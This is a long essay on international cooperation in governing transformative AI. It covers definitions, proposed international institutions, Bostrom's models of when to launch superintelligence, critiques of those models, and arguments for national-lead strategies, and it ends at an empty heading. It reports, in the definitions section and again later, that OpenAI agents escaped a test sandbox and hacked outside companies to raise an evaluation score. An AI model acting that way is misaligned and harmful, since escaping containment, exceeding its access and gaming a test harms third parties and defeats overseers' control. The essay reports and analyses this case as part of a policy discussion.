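# International cooperation in steering transformative AI: weighing the benefits and dangers

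## What it means to steer advanced AI together

International cooperation in steering transformative AI is the attempt by several states to decide together how, and on what terms, the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) is introduced. In its present form the idea is little more than a decade old. Its supporters argue that AI may soon bring changes on the scale of the industrial revolution, that some of the dangers would reach every country wherever developers built the systems, and that competing states will handle those dangers badly. Critics doubt that rivals would keep such an agreement, or expect a safer outcome if one responsible state stays ahead.

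### The kinds of AI at issue

Transformative AI usually means AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or greater than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition comes from Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker. Because it is based on AI's effect on the world, a system with narrow abilities could qualify if it greatly sped up one important science. The definition leaves much to judgment, so Karnofsky added a more concrete one with three alternatives. AI would qualify if it could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that then drove such a transition. It would also qualify if it could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages, at roughly the cost of human labour.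 Finally, an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, would qualify if it became the main driver of the transition. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more. People also use the word "transformative" for much smaller effects. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), for example, mentions talk of AI transforming business organisations.

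Superintelligence is a stricter notion, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all intellectual work. AI could therefore be transformative without being superintelligent, though a superintelligence would very probably be transformative. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) assume cheap machines that can replace almost all human labour, including scientific research, and rates of economic growth perhaps several orders of magnitude above today's. They explore the consequences of this assumption but do not argue that it is likely.

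Official American documents now use "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, so an official title containing those words need not concern superintelligence. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", where they had written "artificial intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that SI in the order means whatever US law already defines as AI, and that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. The existing definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by humans, which is broad enough to include a spam filter. Usage was still mixed in early December, when Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*,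 found both terms on a single State Department page. That page describes Pax Silica, an initiative on the AI supply chain, as the department's "flagship effort on Super Intelligence".

Frontier AI means the most capable systems at a given time, so the systems it covers change from year to year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which independent experts wrote with guidance from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, focuses on much the same class, the most capable general-purpose systems.

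Finally, loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. Official definitions differ over how wide a range of outcomes to include. A case from July 2026 falls short of loss of control in the sense used here because people could still step in, even though the AI systems did what nobody wanted. OpenAI revealed that its own AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced it to pause its own model training.

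### The four things that steering decides

Cooperative steering means that several states jointly decide four things about advanced AI. The first is the pace of development, meaning how fast capabilities grow and whether developers ever have to wait for safety work to catch up. The second is the safeguards (tests, security measures and oversight) that a developer must have in place before it trains or releases a system. The third is who builds advanced AI, which could range from any company that can afford it to a single project under international control. The fourth is who benefits, which covers money, access and having a say.

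Bargaining over one of these usually involves bargaining over another. A state that gives up building frontier systems, or accepts strict rules on them, will want something in return. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggests that an international body could give countries access to safe and advanced AI if they join a system of regulation.

Much existing international work on AI has the more modest aim of harmonising product regulation, so that a company can sell the same system in several markets without meeting different requirements in each. Ho and colleagues list this as an objective separate from safe development and from managing geopolitical risk, and they see its main advantage as reducing friction for innovation and trade. Harmonisation settles part of what safeguards AI should have, but it doesn't change how fast AI is developed, who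 builds it or how the gains are divided.

Companies can coordinate too. Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported that executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord of their own on the day of the order. Such commitments may well strengthen safeguards at the companies that sign, but they cannot bind competitors that don't sign, and foreign governments with an interest in the result have no part in them.

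The third neighbouring concept, a policy that one state sets and others follow, is harder to separate from cooperative steering. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands restrict the sale of certain AI chips and chip-making equipment to China. Their policy affects who can build frontier AI, but the Netherlands followed a course the United States had already taken, and China, which had the most at stake, had no say in it. Allies that could jointly revise such a policy would be steering together in a limited sense, as a club. Ho and colleagues note that like-minded countries reach decisions more easily, but that forming a club may make other countries harder to enlist later.

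### From an essay on arms races to proposals for institutions

Brian Tomasik made an early case for cooperation in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013). Tomasik wrote that in a race, each side becomes more willing to skimp on safety to improve its chances, and that hostility between countries makes them more inclined to use AI as a weapon. Tomasik also expected governments to end up in charge of AI development, because no competent military would leave so powerful a technology in private hands for long. This had not happened by late 2026, but the argument about racing still applies to any competitors who believe the winner gains a great deal.

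Tomasik did not think every effect of rivalry was harmful. Bostrom had argued that competing teams would not share what they learned about controlling AI. Tomasik replied that they would not share advances in capability either, which should slow everyone down, and he left the net effect open. The essay also cites Ted Greenwood, who wrote about nuclear arms control in 1986 and found no agreement that had stopped a technological change the United States both wanted and was able to pursue. Tomasik weighed this against the bans on biological weapons, chemical weapons and blinding lasers, and concluded that agreements on dangerous technologies take effort but are possible. He also considered whether writing about an AI arms race might start one sooner, but thought the danger small because popular films had already made the basic idea familiar.

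Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) added the common good principle. As the reading guide *Superintelligence 28* gives it, developers should create superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals". People agree more easily to share a prize while nobody knows who will win it, which is a reason to adopt the principle early, but at that stage few people think the prize worth discussing. Of the four matters above, the principle directly addresses only who benefits. In a comment included in the guide, Miles Brundage objected that many of Bostrom's proposals depend on AI having low "recalcitrance", Bostrom's word for a system's resistance to further improvement, and so suit a world in which AI, past some point, improves very quickly.

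By 2023 the discussion had turned to international organisations. Ho and ten co-authors, from universities, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, identified eight functions that they might perform and grouped these into four model institutions. The paper left open whether each should be a new body or an extension of an existing one.

**A Commission on Frontier AI**, modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), would bring experts together to establish a common scientific position on the opportunities and risks of advanced AI. The case for it is that experts disagree widely about what advanced AI will do, and governments may have to act before the harm is visible. But the IPCC can draw on far more research. Its most recent assessment at the time had 234 authors from 66 states and used some 14,000 papers, whereas there was little research on the risks of advanced AI, which would leave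 experts with little protection against political pressure. Ho and colleagues thought the aim worthwhile but the chances of consensus uncertain, and suggested that smaller, less formal panels might keep up with the field better.

**An Advanced AI Governance Organization** would set international safety standards, help states implement them and perhaps monitor compliance. Monitoring could range from self-reporting, as in the Paris climate agreement, to inspections of large data centres, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's checks on nuclear material. More intrusive schemes would be harder to agree on. To encourage membership, states might refuse to import AI from countries without certification, much as they close their airspace to flights from countries that lack certification from the international civil aviation body. One concern is that standard-setting may be too slow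 to keep up with AI. Scope could also be a problem, since billions of people already use AI and somebody has to decide which systems are dangerous enough to come under the rules.

**A Frontier AI Collaborative** would be a partnership of governments and companies that acquires or develops advanced AI and distributes it to societies that the market serves poorly. Gavi, which pools money to buy vaccines for poor countries, is one precedent. A second, more speculative purpose is to ease competition between states, which would lose less by falling behind their rivals if a neutral coalition held advanced AI. Both purposes carry the same risk, because general-purpose AI can be misused and distributing it widely gives more people the chance to misuse it. Access may also be a smaller problem for some countries than their lack of the schools, networks and businesses needed to use AI.

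**An AI Safety Project** would bring together leading researchers and give them computing power and access to advanced models to work on making AI reliable and hard to misuse. Its precedents are CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and the fusion project ITER. Companies might refuse access because outsiders who can study a model closely can also copy it. The project could also draw safety researchers away from the companies building these systems, where their advice may matter most.

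This list unevenly covers the four matters to be decided in steering AI. All the institutions have some bearing on safeguards. The Collaborative deals with who benefits, and it might build AI itself. But none of the eight functions is to decide how fast development should go. Controls on inputs such as chips could slow it, but Ho and colleagues discuss these mainly as a way to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading and to make monitoring easier. They mention high-stakes agreements on AI development by states as a more distant case.

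### The frontier in late 2026

That case is no longer distant. In early December 2026 three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had the strongest publicly available models, and Chinese developers were some months behind. A few private companies build these systems, and most of them answer to one of two governments, so the number of states whose consent is indispensable is fairly small. This does not quite match either situation Tomasik considered, a contest between governments or a free-for-all among a dozen private developers.

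The automation of AI research has made the matter urgent. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement calling for international tools to control the speed of AI development, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating such research. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the chief executive of Anthropic, who are well placed to know, though their companies also gain from being thought close to a breakthrough. Once AI systems do much of the work of improving AI, each generation can help produce the next one sooner. Nobody knows how strong this effect will be, but if it is strong, Brundage's condition holds, and a small lead might become a large one in the time diplomats normally need to agree on an agenda.

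The benefits and dangers of advanced AI both cross borders. A medicine discovered with AI in one country can cure patients in another, and a cyberweapon or an engineered pathogen can travel just as far. Ho and colleagues conclude that national regulation may fail to manage the risks even within the state that adopts it, because people can use AI products from abroad and suffer from accidents abroad. Yet the companies and governments that make the decisions are competing with one another. Bostrom and colleagues describe how competition can lead developers to spend less on safety research, become less willing to accept delays for testing, and avoid methods of control that make a system slower or weaker. A state that holds back bears the disadvantages of delay alone, while everyone shares the added safety, much of which is lost if a rival presses on.

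## Weighing the benefits against the dangers: how long is it worth waiting?

Choosing when to launch superintelligence would be difficult even if humanity could decide as a single person would, without rivals, and everyone agreed on the facts. An early launch would bring new medicine and wealth to people who would otherwise die before seeing them. A later launch would give researchers time to make the system less likely to kill everybody. Philosophers and economists have tried to calculate how long a delay is worth accepting, and their answers range from none to millions of years. Much of this range comes from disagreement about whose lives to count rather than about AI.

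### Surgery or Russian roulette

Critics of AI development sometimes compare building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) rejects the comparison because someone who declines to play roulette is safe. He prefers the example of a patient with severe heart disease. An operation might kill the patient, but without it the disease probably will before long, and success would bring many healthy years. The patient may do well to wait for a more skilful surgeon, though every week of waiting also carries a risk. The disease stands for ordinary mortality. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom expects that a superintelligence that did what people wanted could cure most causes of death, including ageing.

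The paper takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal view also counts the interests of everyone who might live later, which makes human extinction far worse than the deaths of the eight billion people now alive. Bostrom leaves the impersonal analysis for future work, and his numbers depend heavily on that choice.

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person alive today has about 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He assumes that with superintelligence, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of some 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills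 everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

The general version uses hazard rates. A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a given bad event happens, if it has not happened yet. Let m₀ be the yearly hazard of death before the launch and m₁ the hazard after a successful one. With a constant hazard, life expectancy is one divided by the hazard, so 40 years corresponds to an m₀ of 2.5% and 1,400 years to an m₁ of about 0.07%. Let q₀ and q₁ stand for the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching now is then better than never launching if

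x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

The fraction on the right is the value of the life that people risk losing, divided by the value of the life they may gain. If life after the launch is twice as good as life today, the cut-off rises from 97.1% to 98.6%. If medicine adds only 20 years, so that people can expect 60 years instead of 40, the cut-off falls to about 33%.

The 97% figure comes almost entirely from the assumption that superintelligence defeats ageing. It also depends on treating 1,400 years of life as 35 times as valuable as 40, and few people would accept a bet on those terms. Bostrom says that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" would be highly misleading. The calculation shows only that developing superintelligence raises life expectancy as long as the risk is below 97%.

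### Choosing a date

A real chooser could also launch later. Bostrom therefore lets the risk of catastrophe fall by a fixed percentage each year as safety research advances, while people go on dying at the ordinary rate. The launch date that gives people alive today the longest life expectancy is

t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

Here p₀ is the risk of launching today, ln is the natural logarithm, and r is the continuous rate at which the risk declines (about 0.105 if the risk falls by 10% a year). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best launch date is today. Some results follow.

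| Yearly fall in risk | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | now | now | now | now | now |
| 1% | now | now | now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The paper prints 14.3 years in place of 31.4, a slip that a reader found by rerunning the formula.

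The best delay is longest when the starting risk is high and safety research makes slow but real progress. If progress is very fast, a short wait removes most of the danger. If there is hardly any progress, people die while waiting and get little in return. This is why the top row shows an immediate launch even at a 95% risk of universal death. A 5% chance of living 1,400 years is worth 70 years on average, which is more than the 40 years people would otherwise expect.

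Bostrom then changes the assumptions about what people want. One change is to add a discount rate, so that people care less about a year of life the further off it is. At 3% a year, the 1,400 years are equivalent to about 33 years in the present, and the 40 years to about 18. This lowers the cut-off for launching now rather than never from 97% to about 44%. A better quality of life after the launch favours launching earlier, while risk aversion, which Bostrom sets at a level typical of studies of health choices, favours waiting. For a starting risk of 50%, the best delays are as follows.

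| Assumptions | No safety progress | 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | now | now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 3% discount rate | never | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 3% discount rate, life after launch twice as good | now | now | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| The same, with risk aversion | now | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

In the left-hand columns the answer swings between "now" and "never" according to people's tastes. In the last column tastes hardly matter.

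Discounting can also favour an earlier launch. If life after the launch would be much better than life now, an impatient person wants it soon, so a higher discount rate brings the best date forward. But a bigger prize can justify only so much risk, because it increases the loss from a failed launch as well as the loss from each year of delay. With a 3% discount rate and risk falling by 10% a year, even an infinitely good future would not justify launching at once if the risk were above about 34%. A short wait would raise people's chance of reaching that future by more than ordinary deaths would lower it.

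Even the cautious versions of the model involve a lot of danger. With risk aversion included and risk falling by 10% a year, the chance of catastrophe at the best launch date is between 18% and 22% for every starting risk of 20% or more. It falls to about 4% if safety research halves the risk each year. "Optimal" in these tables means best for the life expectancy and preferences that Bostrom assumes, so an optimal launch can still be about as dangerous as one round of Russian roulette, a comparison he rejects.

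### Moving fast, then pausing

In the calculations so far, risk falls at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks this is unrealistic because researchers can now study only the forerunners of the system that will matter. Once that system exists, they can run it in confinement, look for ways it fails and use its abilities in their own work. He expects rapid progress at that point, then a slowdown once the easier problems are solved. In his scenarios, risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months after the system arrives, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for the following five years, and 2% a year from then on.

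If the capability is five years away and risk falls by 5% a year until then, the best pause between having the system and deploying it depends on the risk today. The best pause is about nine months if that risk is 20%, 1.3 years if it is 50%, and five years if it is 95%. A pause of 1.3 years recurs in Bostrom's results because that is when the burst ends and further waiting brings much less benefit.

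If the chooser can also speed up the earlier stage, doing so is often best. In the same case, with a risk of 50%, the best plan is to skip the five years of preparation, get the capability at once and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". For starting risks of 80% or more, hurrying is no longer worthwhile in this scenario, though it is in some scenarios where the capability is further off.

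He also adds safety tests. In this model, a system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk, so a test can expose a very dangerous system but can hardly distinguish a risk of 10% from one of 20%. With tests, the best plan is a rule for responding to results rather than a fixed launch date. In the five-year case with an unknown starting risk, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the risk at launch from about 20% to 17%. In some other cases, good results allow an earlier launch. Testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to change their plans in response to the results.

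The advice to move quickly depends on two assumptions that are more doubtful than the arithmetic. One is the burst of safety progress, whose size is Bostrom's guess. The other is that a system does no catastrophic harm until somebody deploys it. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 suggests that the period of study can itself be dangerous. Bostrom allows for a more dangerous world around that time by doubling the ordinary death rate, which makes the best pauses somewhat shorter, but he doesn't model a confined system getting out. If that could happen, hurrying to build the system would bring forward part of the risk that the pause is supposed to reduce.

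### Whose survival is at stake

As an illustration, suppose the only goal is to maximise the chance of surviving until a successful launch, ignoring the value of the years before it. The launch risk P starts at P₀ and falls as P₀e^(−kt), where k is the rate at which safety work reduces it and t is the time in years. The background hazard m is the yearly chance that something else kills whoever is waiting. The chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is then e^(−mt) × (1 − P).

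Waiting slightly longer has a cost of m × (1 − P), because those who are waiting may die and so miss a launch that would have succeeded. It has a benefit of k × P, the amount by which the launch becomes safer. The best moment comes when the two are equal:

P = m / (m + k)

It is better to wait if the risk is above this level and to launch if it is below. Suppose P₀ is 20%. For an average person alive today, m is about 2.5% a year. For civilisation as a whole it is much smaller, because individuals die without humanity dying out. We can use 0.1% a year as an illustration, though nobody knows the true figure.

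| Rate of safety progress (k, per year) | Individual hazard, 2.5% a year | Hazard to civilisation, 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | launch now | wait about 79 years |
| 0.1 | launch now | wait about 30 years |
| 0.5 | wait about 3 years | wait about 9 years |

In the middle row, both choosers have the same beliefs about AI. An immediate launch has an 80% chance of success. After a 30-year wait, the launch risk falls to 1%, and civilisation has about a 96% chance of surviving both the wait and the launch. But the average person has only about a 47% chance of living to see that launch, so waiting is the better choice only for someone who puts civilisation's survival ahead of their own. Bostrom's own formula, which counts the years before launch, gives the individual a wait of eight months on nearly the same figures, so leaving those years out changes little.

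A government's position may lie between the two. If k is 0.1, a government that fears a 1% yearly chance of being destroyed in war would be ready to launch at a risk of about 9%, while humanity as a whole would do better to wait until the risk was 1%. Rivalry can raise m in this way before anyone makes a reckless decision.

### Counting people who do not yet exist

Bostrom himself made the best-known argument for patience, in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He argued that if future people count as much as present ones, delay loses an enormous amount of value, because a civilisation spread across many galaxies could support vast numbers of good lives and every year of delay forgoes some of them. But the resources for those lives will last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would use up a tiny fraction of that time, whereas extinction would lose all of it. Bostrom concluded that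 reducing existential risk (the risk of extinction, or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects) by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. The order of magnitude follows from the fact that one per cent of a billion years is ten million years.

Bostrom later made the same point in terms of lives. In a 2013 paper, which the mathematician Haggstrom cites in *Full speed ahead!*, he valued cutting existential risk by one millionth of a percentage point at no less than a hundred times the value of a million human lives. By that measure, the 170,000 deaths each day, though terrible, would hardly affect the best launch date.

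Taking an impersonal view does not, however, mean waiting for ever. The formula P = m/(m + k) applies to civilisation too. While war, engineered diseases or other technologies threaten civilisation, m is above zero, so there is some level of risk at which it should launch an advanced AI. The AI might also protect civilisation from those threats. In the middle row of the table, somebody who puts the threats at 1% a year instead of 0.1% would wait about eight years instead of 30.

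The argument for leaving future people out is that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. If a couple decide not to have a child, no child exists who has lost anything. But this reasoning has uncomfortable implications when everyone follows it. Parfit, in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, imagines that people discover how to live for a thousand years in a way that leaves them unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and after they die human history ends. On a strict person-affecting view, nothing has gone wrong, since everyone who ever existed got what they wanted. Many people will feel that something has gone wrong, and they should be wary of tables that give no weight to the end of history. Bostrom's case is harsher than Parfit's because the people alive today may also lose their own lives.

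### Economic models of growth and catastrophe

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how many years a planner should run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the answer depends very strongly on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

In a calculation along the lines of Jones's model, how long to run the AI depends strongly on which of two standard economic assumptions the planner makes about well-being. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year at an extinction risk of 1% a year, and people at first value a year of life at six times their yearly consumption. Continuing is worthwhile until a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption, ten being the ratio of the growth rate to the risk. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, the planner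 should run the AI for 40 years, by which time consumption has grown about 55-fold and the total chance of extinction is one in three. If well-being instead levels off towards a ceiling as wealth grows, the planner should stop after four or five years, with a total risk of about 4%.

Bostrom reports that Jones's planner tolerates far more cumulative risk if AI also reduces mortality. A rich person gains little from a second fortune, but a second lifetime may be worth nearly as much as the first, so longer life remains a strong reason to take risks even when more consumption no longer is. In both Jones's and Bostrom's analyses, then, the willingness to take very large risks comes mainly from the hope of longer lives. A reader who expects AI to bring mostly material wealth has reason to be much more cautious than Bostrom's tables suggest. Jones's basic model does not include safety research,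 however. The yearly risk is constant, so a pause would not lower it.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, gives a different reason for going slowly. It assumes that nobody knows at first how harmful a powerful new technology will be, that society learns this over time, and that some industries cannot easily go back after adopting it. Waiting therefore brings information, even if the technology gets no safer. In the model, the best course is to adopt the technology gradually and speed up if no disaster occurs. If the possible damage is large and increases with the technology's power, the prospect of faster economic growth can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. The result applies only partly to superintelligence, because the paper is mainly concerned with misuse and harms short of extinction, and because gradual adoption teaches little about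 a danger that appears only at full strength.

There is also an economic argument for speed that gives future generations full weight. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020), which he later developed with Philip Trammell, starts from the idea that humanity is in a "time of perils", advanced enough to build weapons that could destroy it but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety. As people grow richer, they value further consumption less and survival more, so they spend more on protection. Faster growth can therefore raise the danger in the short run but improve the chance of surviving in the long run, by getting people through the dangerous period sooner.

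Faster growth can lower the total risk of catastrophe, even if it raises the yearly risk, by shortening the dangerous period enough. A century with a catastrophe risk of 0.2% a year carries a total risk of about 18%. If faster growth shortened the period to 50 years but raised the yearly risk to 0.3%, the total would be about 14%. The argument works for dangers that continue as long as humanity remains vulnerable, such as nuclear war. It is weaker for dangers from the transition itself, since arriving sooner does not make a badly prepared transition safer. How far it applies to AI depends on which kind of danger is larger and whether rich societies spend their wealth on safety in time.

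### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom's paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* drew strong criticism, mostly for what it left out. Haggstrom complains that Bostrom protects himself by presenting the results as consequences of a view he need not hold, while readers in power may take them as advice. In the online discussion of the paper, Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, added that by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have staked everything on faint hopes of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out as a result.

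Bostrom answered that he would not defend the person-affecting view as the correct one, all things considered. He regards it as one component of a more plausible ethics, worth working out on its own before combining it with others. He also thinks governments come closer to serving their existing citizens than to treating all possible future people equally, citing how little they spend on the distant future and how much debt they leave to it. Habryka accepted that people care less about the future than about the present, but denied that they are indifferent to it. He argued that governments plan for nuclear waste over centuries, and that almost any politician would consider it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile.

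Habryka seems right on this point, and it matters because even a little concern for the future can justify a much longer wait. One participant reran the model on the assumption that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait before launch rose from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, still far above 40, while the risk at launch fell from nearly 19% to about 6%. For people willing to give up half their life expectancy, the wait was at least 28 years in every case the participant examined. If safety research makes no progress, such a sacrifice achieves nothing. Bostrom's best dates are therefore far less firm than their decimals suggest, because a long delay often takes from existing people only a modest share of what they stand to gain.

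Other critics questioned the figure of 1,400 years. Bostrom conceded that he had picked it somewhat arbitrarily, to illustrate that life expectancy can rise despite a high risk. His later models depend on it less, since with discounting even a billion-year lifespan would not always lead to an immediate launch. A harder question is who would get the treatment, because the simple model uses only the average life expectancy. If one person in ten gained 1,400 years and the rest kept their 40, the cut-off would fall from 97% to about 77%, and nine people in ten would be risking their lives for somebody else's benefit. If only a few thousand billionaires gained, it would fall almost to zero. States deciding together could easily run into this problem, because countries with no promise of access would have little reason to accept the risk.

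Medicine might also lengthen lives without superintelligence, and Bostrom agrees that this would justify waiting longer. He calculates that if the capability were available today with a risk of 50%, and ordinary mortality then fell to the level he expects from superintelligence, the best pause would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to about 15 years with a discount rate of 1.5%. But he doesn't estimate how likely such progress is, and critics reasonably found this omission strange in a paper that handles other uncertainties so thoroughly. He replied that progress against ageing has been slow, though narrower AI might speed it up, which would be another reason to place any pause late.

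Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that people value more than the length and quality of their own lives. They want their children to have happy lives, they want the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they can understand. Bostrom replied that the effects of family affection roughly cancel out, because a grandparent may accept delay for a grandchild's sake while the grandchild may want to hurry for the grandparent's. This is a fair reply, but it covers only people who already exist. Bostrom said the wish for the world not to end belongs in the impersonal analysis he had set aside. This largely concedes Kulveit's point, since existing people have that wish now.

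Some participants also noted that death is the worst outcome in the model. Lasting enslavement by a hostile system, or by the people who controlled it, would be worse. Any real chance of it lowers the risk a person should accept, but nobody has estimated well by how much.

The surgery comparison is also weak because a patient consents to an operation, and nobody else dies if it fails. Haggstrom thinks that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before a launch, and he is troubled that the paper does not discuss consent. Bostrom responds that one can analyse a choice without settling who should make it. Yet his own results show why the question of who decides is hard to avoid. Old, sick and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait, so an early launch suits them better than it suits people who are young and comfortable. He argues that if policy gives extra weight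 to the worst off, the best date for everyone is earlier. Whoever chooses the date will be choosing it for many people who would have preferred another.

### What waiting has to achieve

In all the models that allow for safety progress, delay is valuable to the extent that it lowers the danger, and the best length of delay depends on how fast this happens. Bostrom's yearly rates of risk reduction, from zero to 99%, are assumptions chosen to cover the possibilities, and nobody has measured the real rate. It also depends on how the time is used. A year in which researchers can study the most advanced systems with plenty of computing power should reduce risk by more than a year in which laboratories stand idle. A pause can even increase the danger, for instance if development moves somewhere less careful.

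Unlike any real developer, the single chooser can also stop for as long as the calculation requires. Bostrom notes that a leading developer could use its lead to take extra precautions, but he puts the leads of early 2026 at a few months, and his own scenarios often call for pauses of a year or longer. If competitors are that close, a developer acting alone cannot take the pause that would be best even for the people now alive, and even on assumptions that favour speed. Bostrom suggests that evenly matched American and Chinese projects might both suspend large training runs for a limited time, perhaps with inspectors to confirm that their biggest computing centres were idle.

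Faster safety progress would make such an agreement easier to reach. In the illustration above, when k is 0.01, people who count only their own survival want to launch at once, while people who want civilisation to survive want to wait 79 years. When k is 0.5, the first group wants to wait three years and the second nine. Two governments might be able to bargain over the remaining six-year difference.

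## The alternative: national strategies for staying ahead

A bargain over when to launch superintelligence works only if each government trusts the other or can verify its compliance. A government that expects to do neither may prefer to rely on its own lead. In a national-lead strategy, a state or the bloc it leads seeks safety and advantage by staying ahead of its rivals. Supporters of such strategies mostly agree that advanced AI is dangerous, but they expect someone to build it regardless, so they care most about who builds it first and how far ahead of rivals they are when they do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls the coming transition "both turbulent and inevitable" in *The Adolescence of Technology*.

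### A decisive national lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a national lead in *Situational Awareness* (2024), especially in its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*. His first example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition with military technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition had 292 deaths and Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to provide billions of automated scientists and engineers, who would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years could then be as decisive as the coalition's was over Iraq. He thinks it might even let the leader destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them.

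If so, it matters a great deal which government gets there first. A dictator with obedient robotic soldiers and police would no longer have to fear a coup or an uprising, and might rule permanently. Aschenbrenner bases his case partly on the merits of American values, but he also says he doesn't know what the right values are, and wants a world in which people can still experiment and correct their mistakes.

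Aschenbrenner argues that a large lead would give a country time to make AI safe. He expects an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. At some point during it, developers may need to pause for six months, or to move much of their computing power to alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. A country could do this and stay ahead if it led by two years, but probably not if it led by two months. The leader could later offer other countries peaceful uses of AI if they accept its safety rules. Aschenbrenner considers a treaty between equals "fanciful", because any government alarmed enough to sign one would also see that a lead of a few months might become permanent, and would be strongly tempted to break the treaty.

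The strategy requires huge data centres, the electricity to run them and much tighter security. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought China could easily steal the key algorithms from American laboratories, or even the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. He proposed that the US government take over the leading laboratories. Dubach points out in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that this proposal depends on rapid gains in capability, decisive military stakes and AI that stays controllable. The argument for safety depends on the last of these. If six months of extra work cannot make the systems controllable, a country with a two-year lead will still lose control of them.

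Also in 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches the most capable people at every kind of intellectual work. One argument for a single project is that it could end the race among American companies, whose closest competitors are mostly each other.

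The Trump administration took a different approach in "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan", published in July 2025. The plan leaves development to private companies and tries to help them by removing regulation, speeding up the construction of data centres and promoting exports of American AI to allies. It also calls for research into how AI systems work and how to control them. But it sets no conditions under which anybody would slow down, and Aschenbrenner thinks a lead is safe because it gives the leader room to do so.

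Another argument for speed holds even if the United States does not win. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers, Sarah Kreps argues that much of the danger lies in the long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, when governments may misjudge one another. Faster development would shorten that period. This helps only if AGI's arrival makes the balance of power clearer, but rapid improvement afterwards could easily make that balance harder to judge.

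### A coalition that bargains from strength

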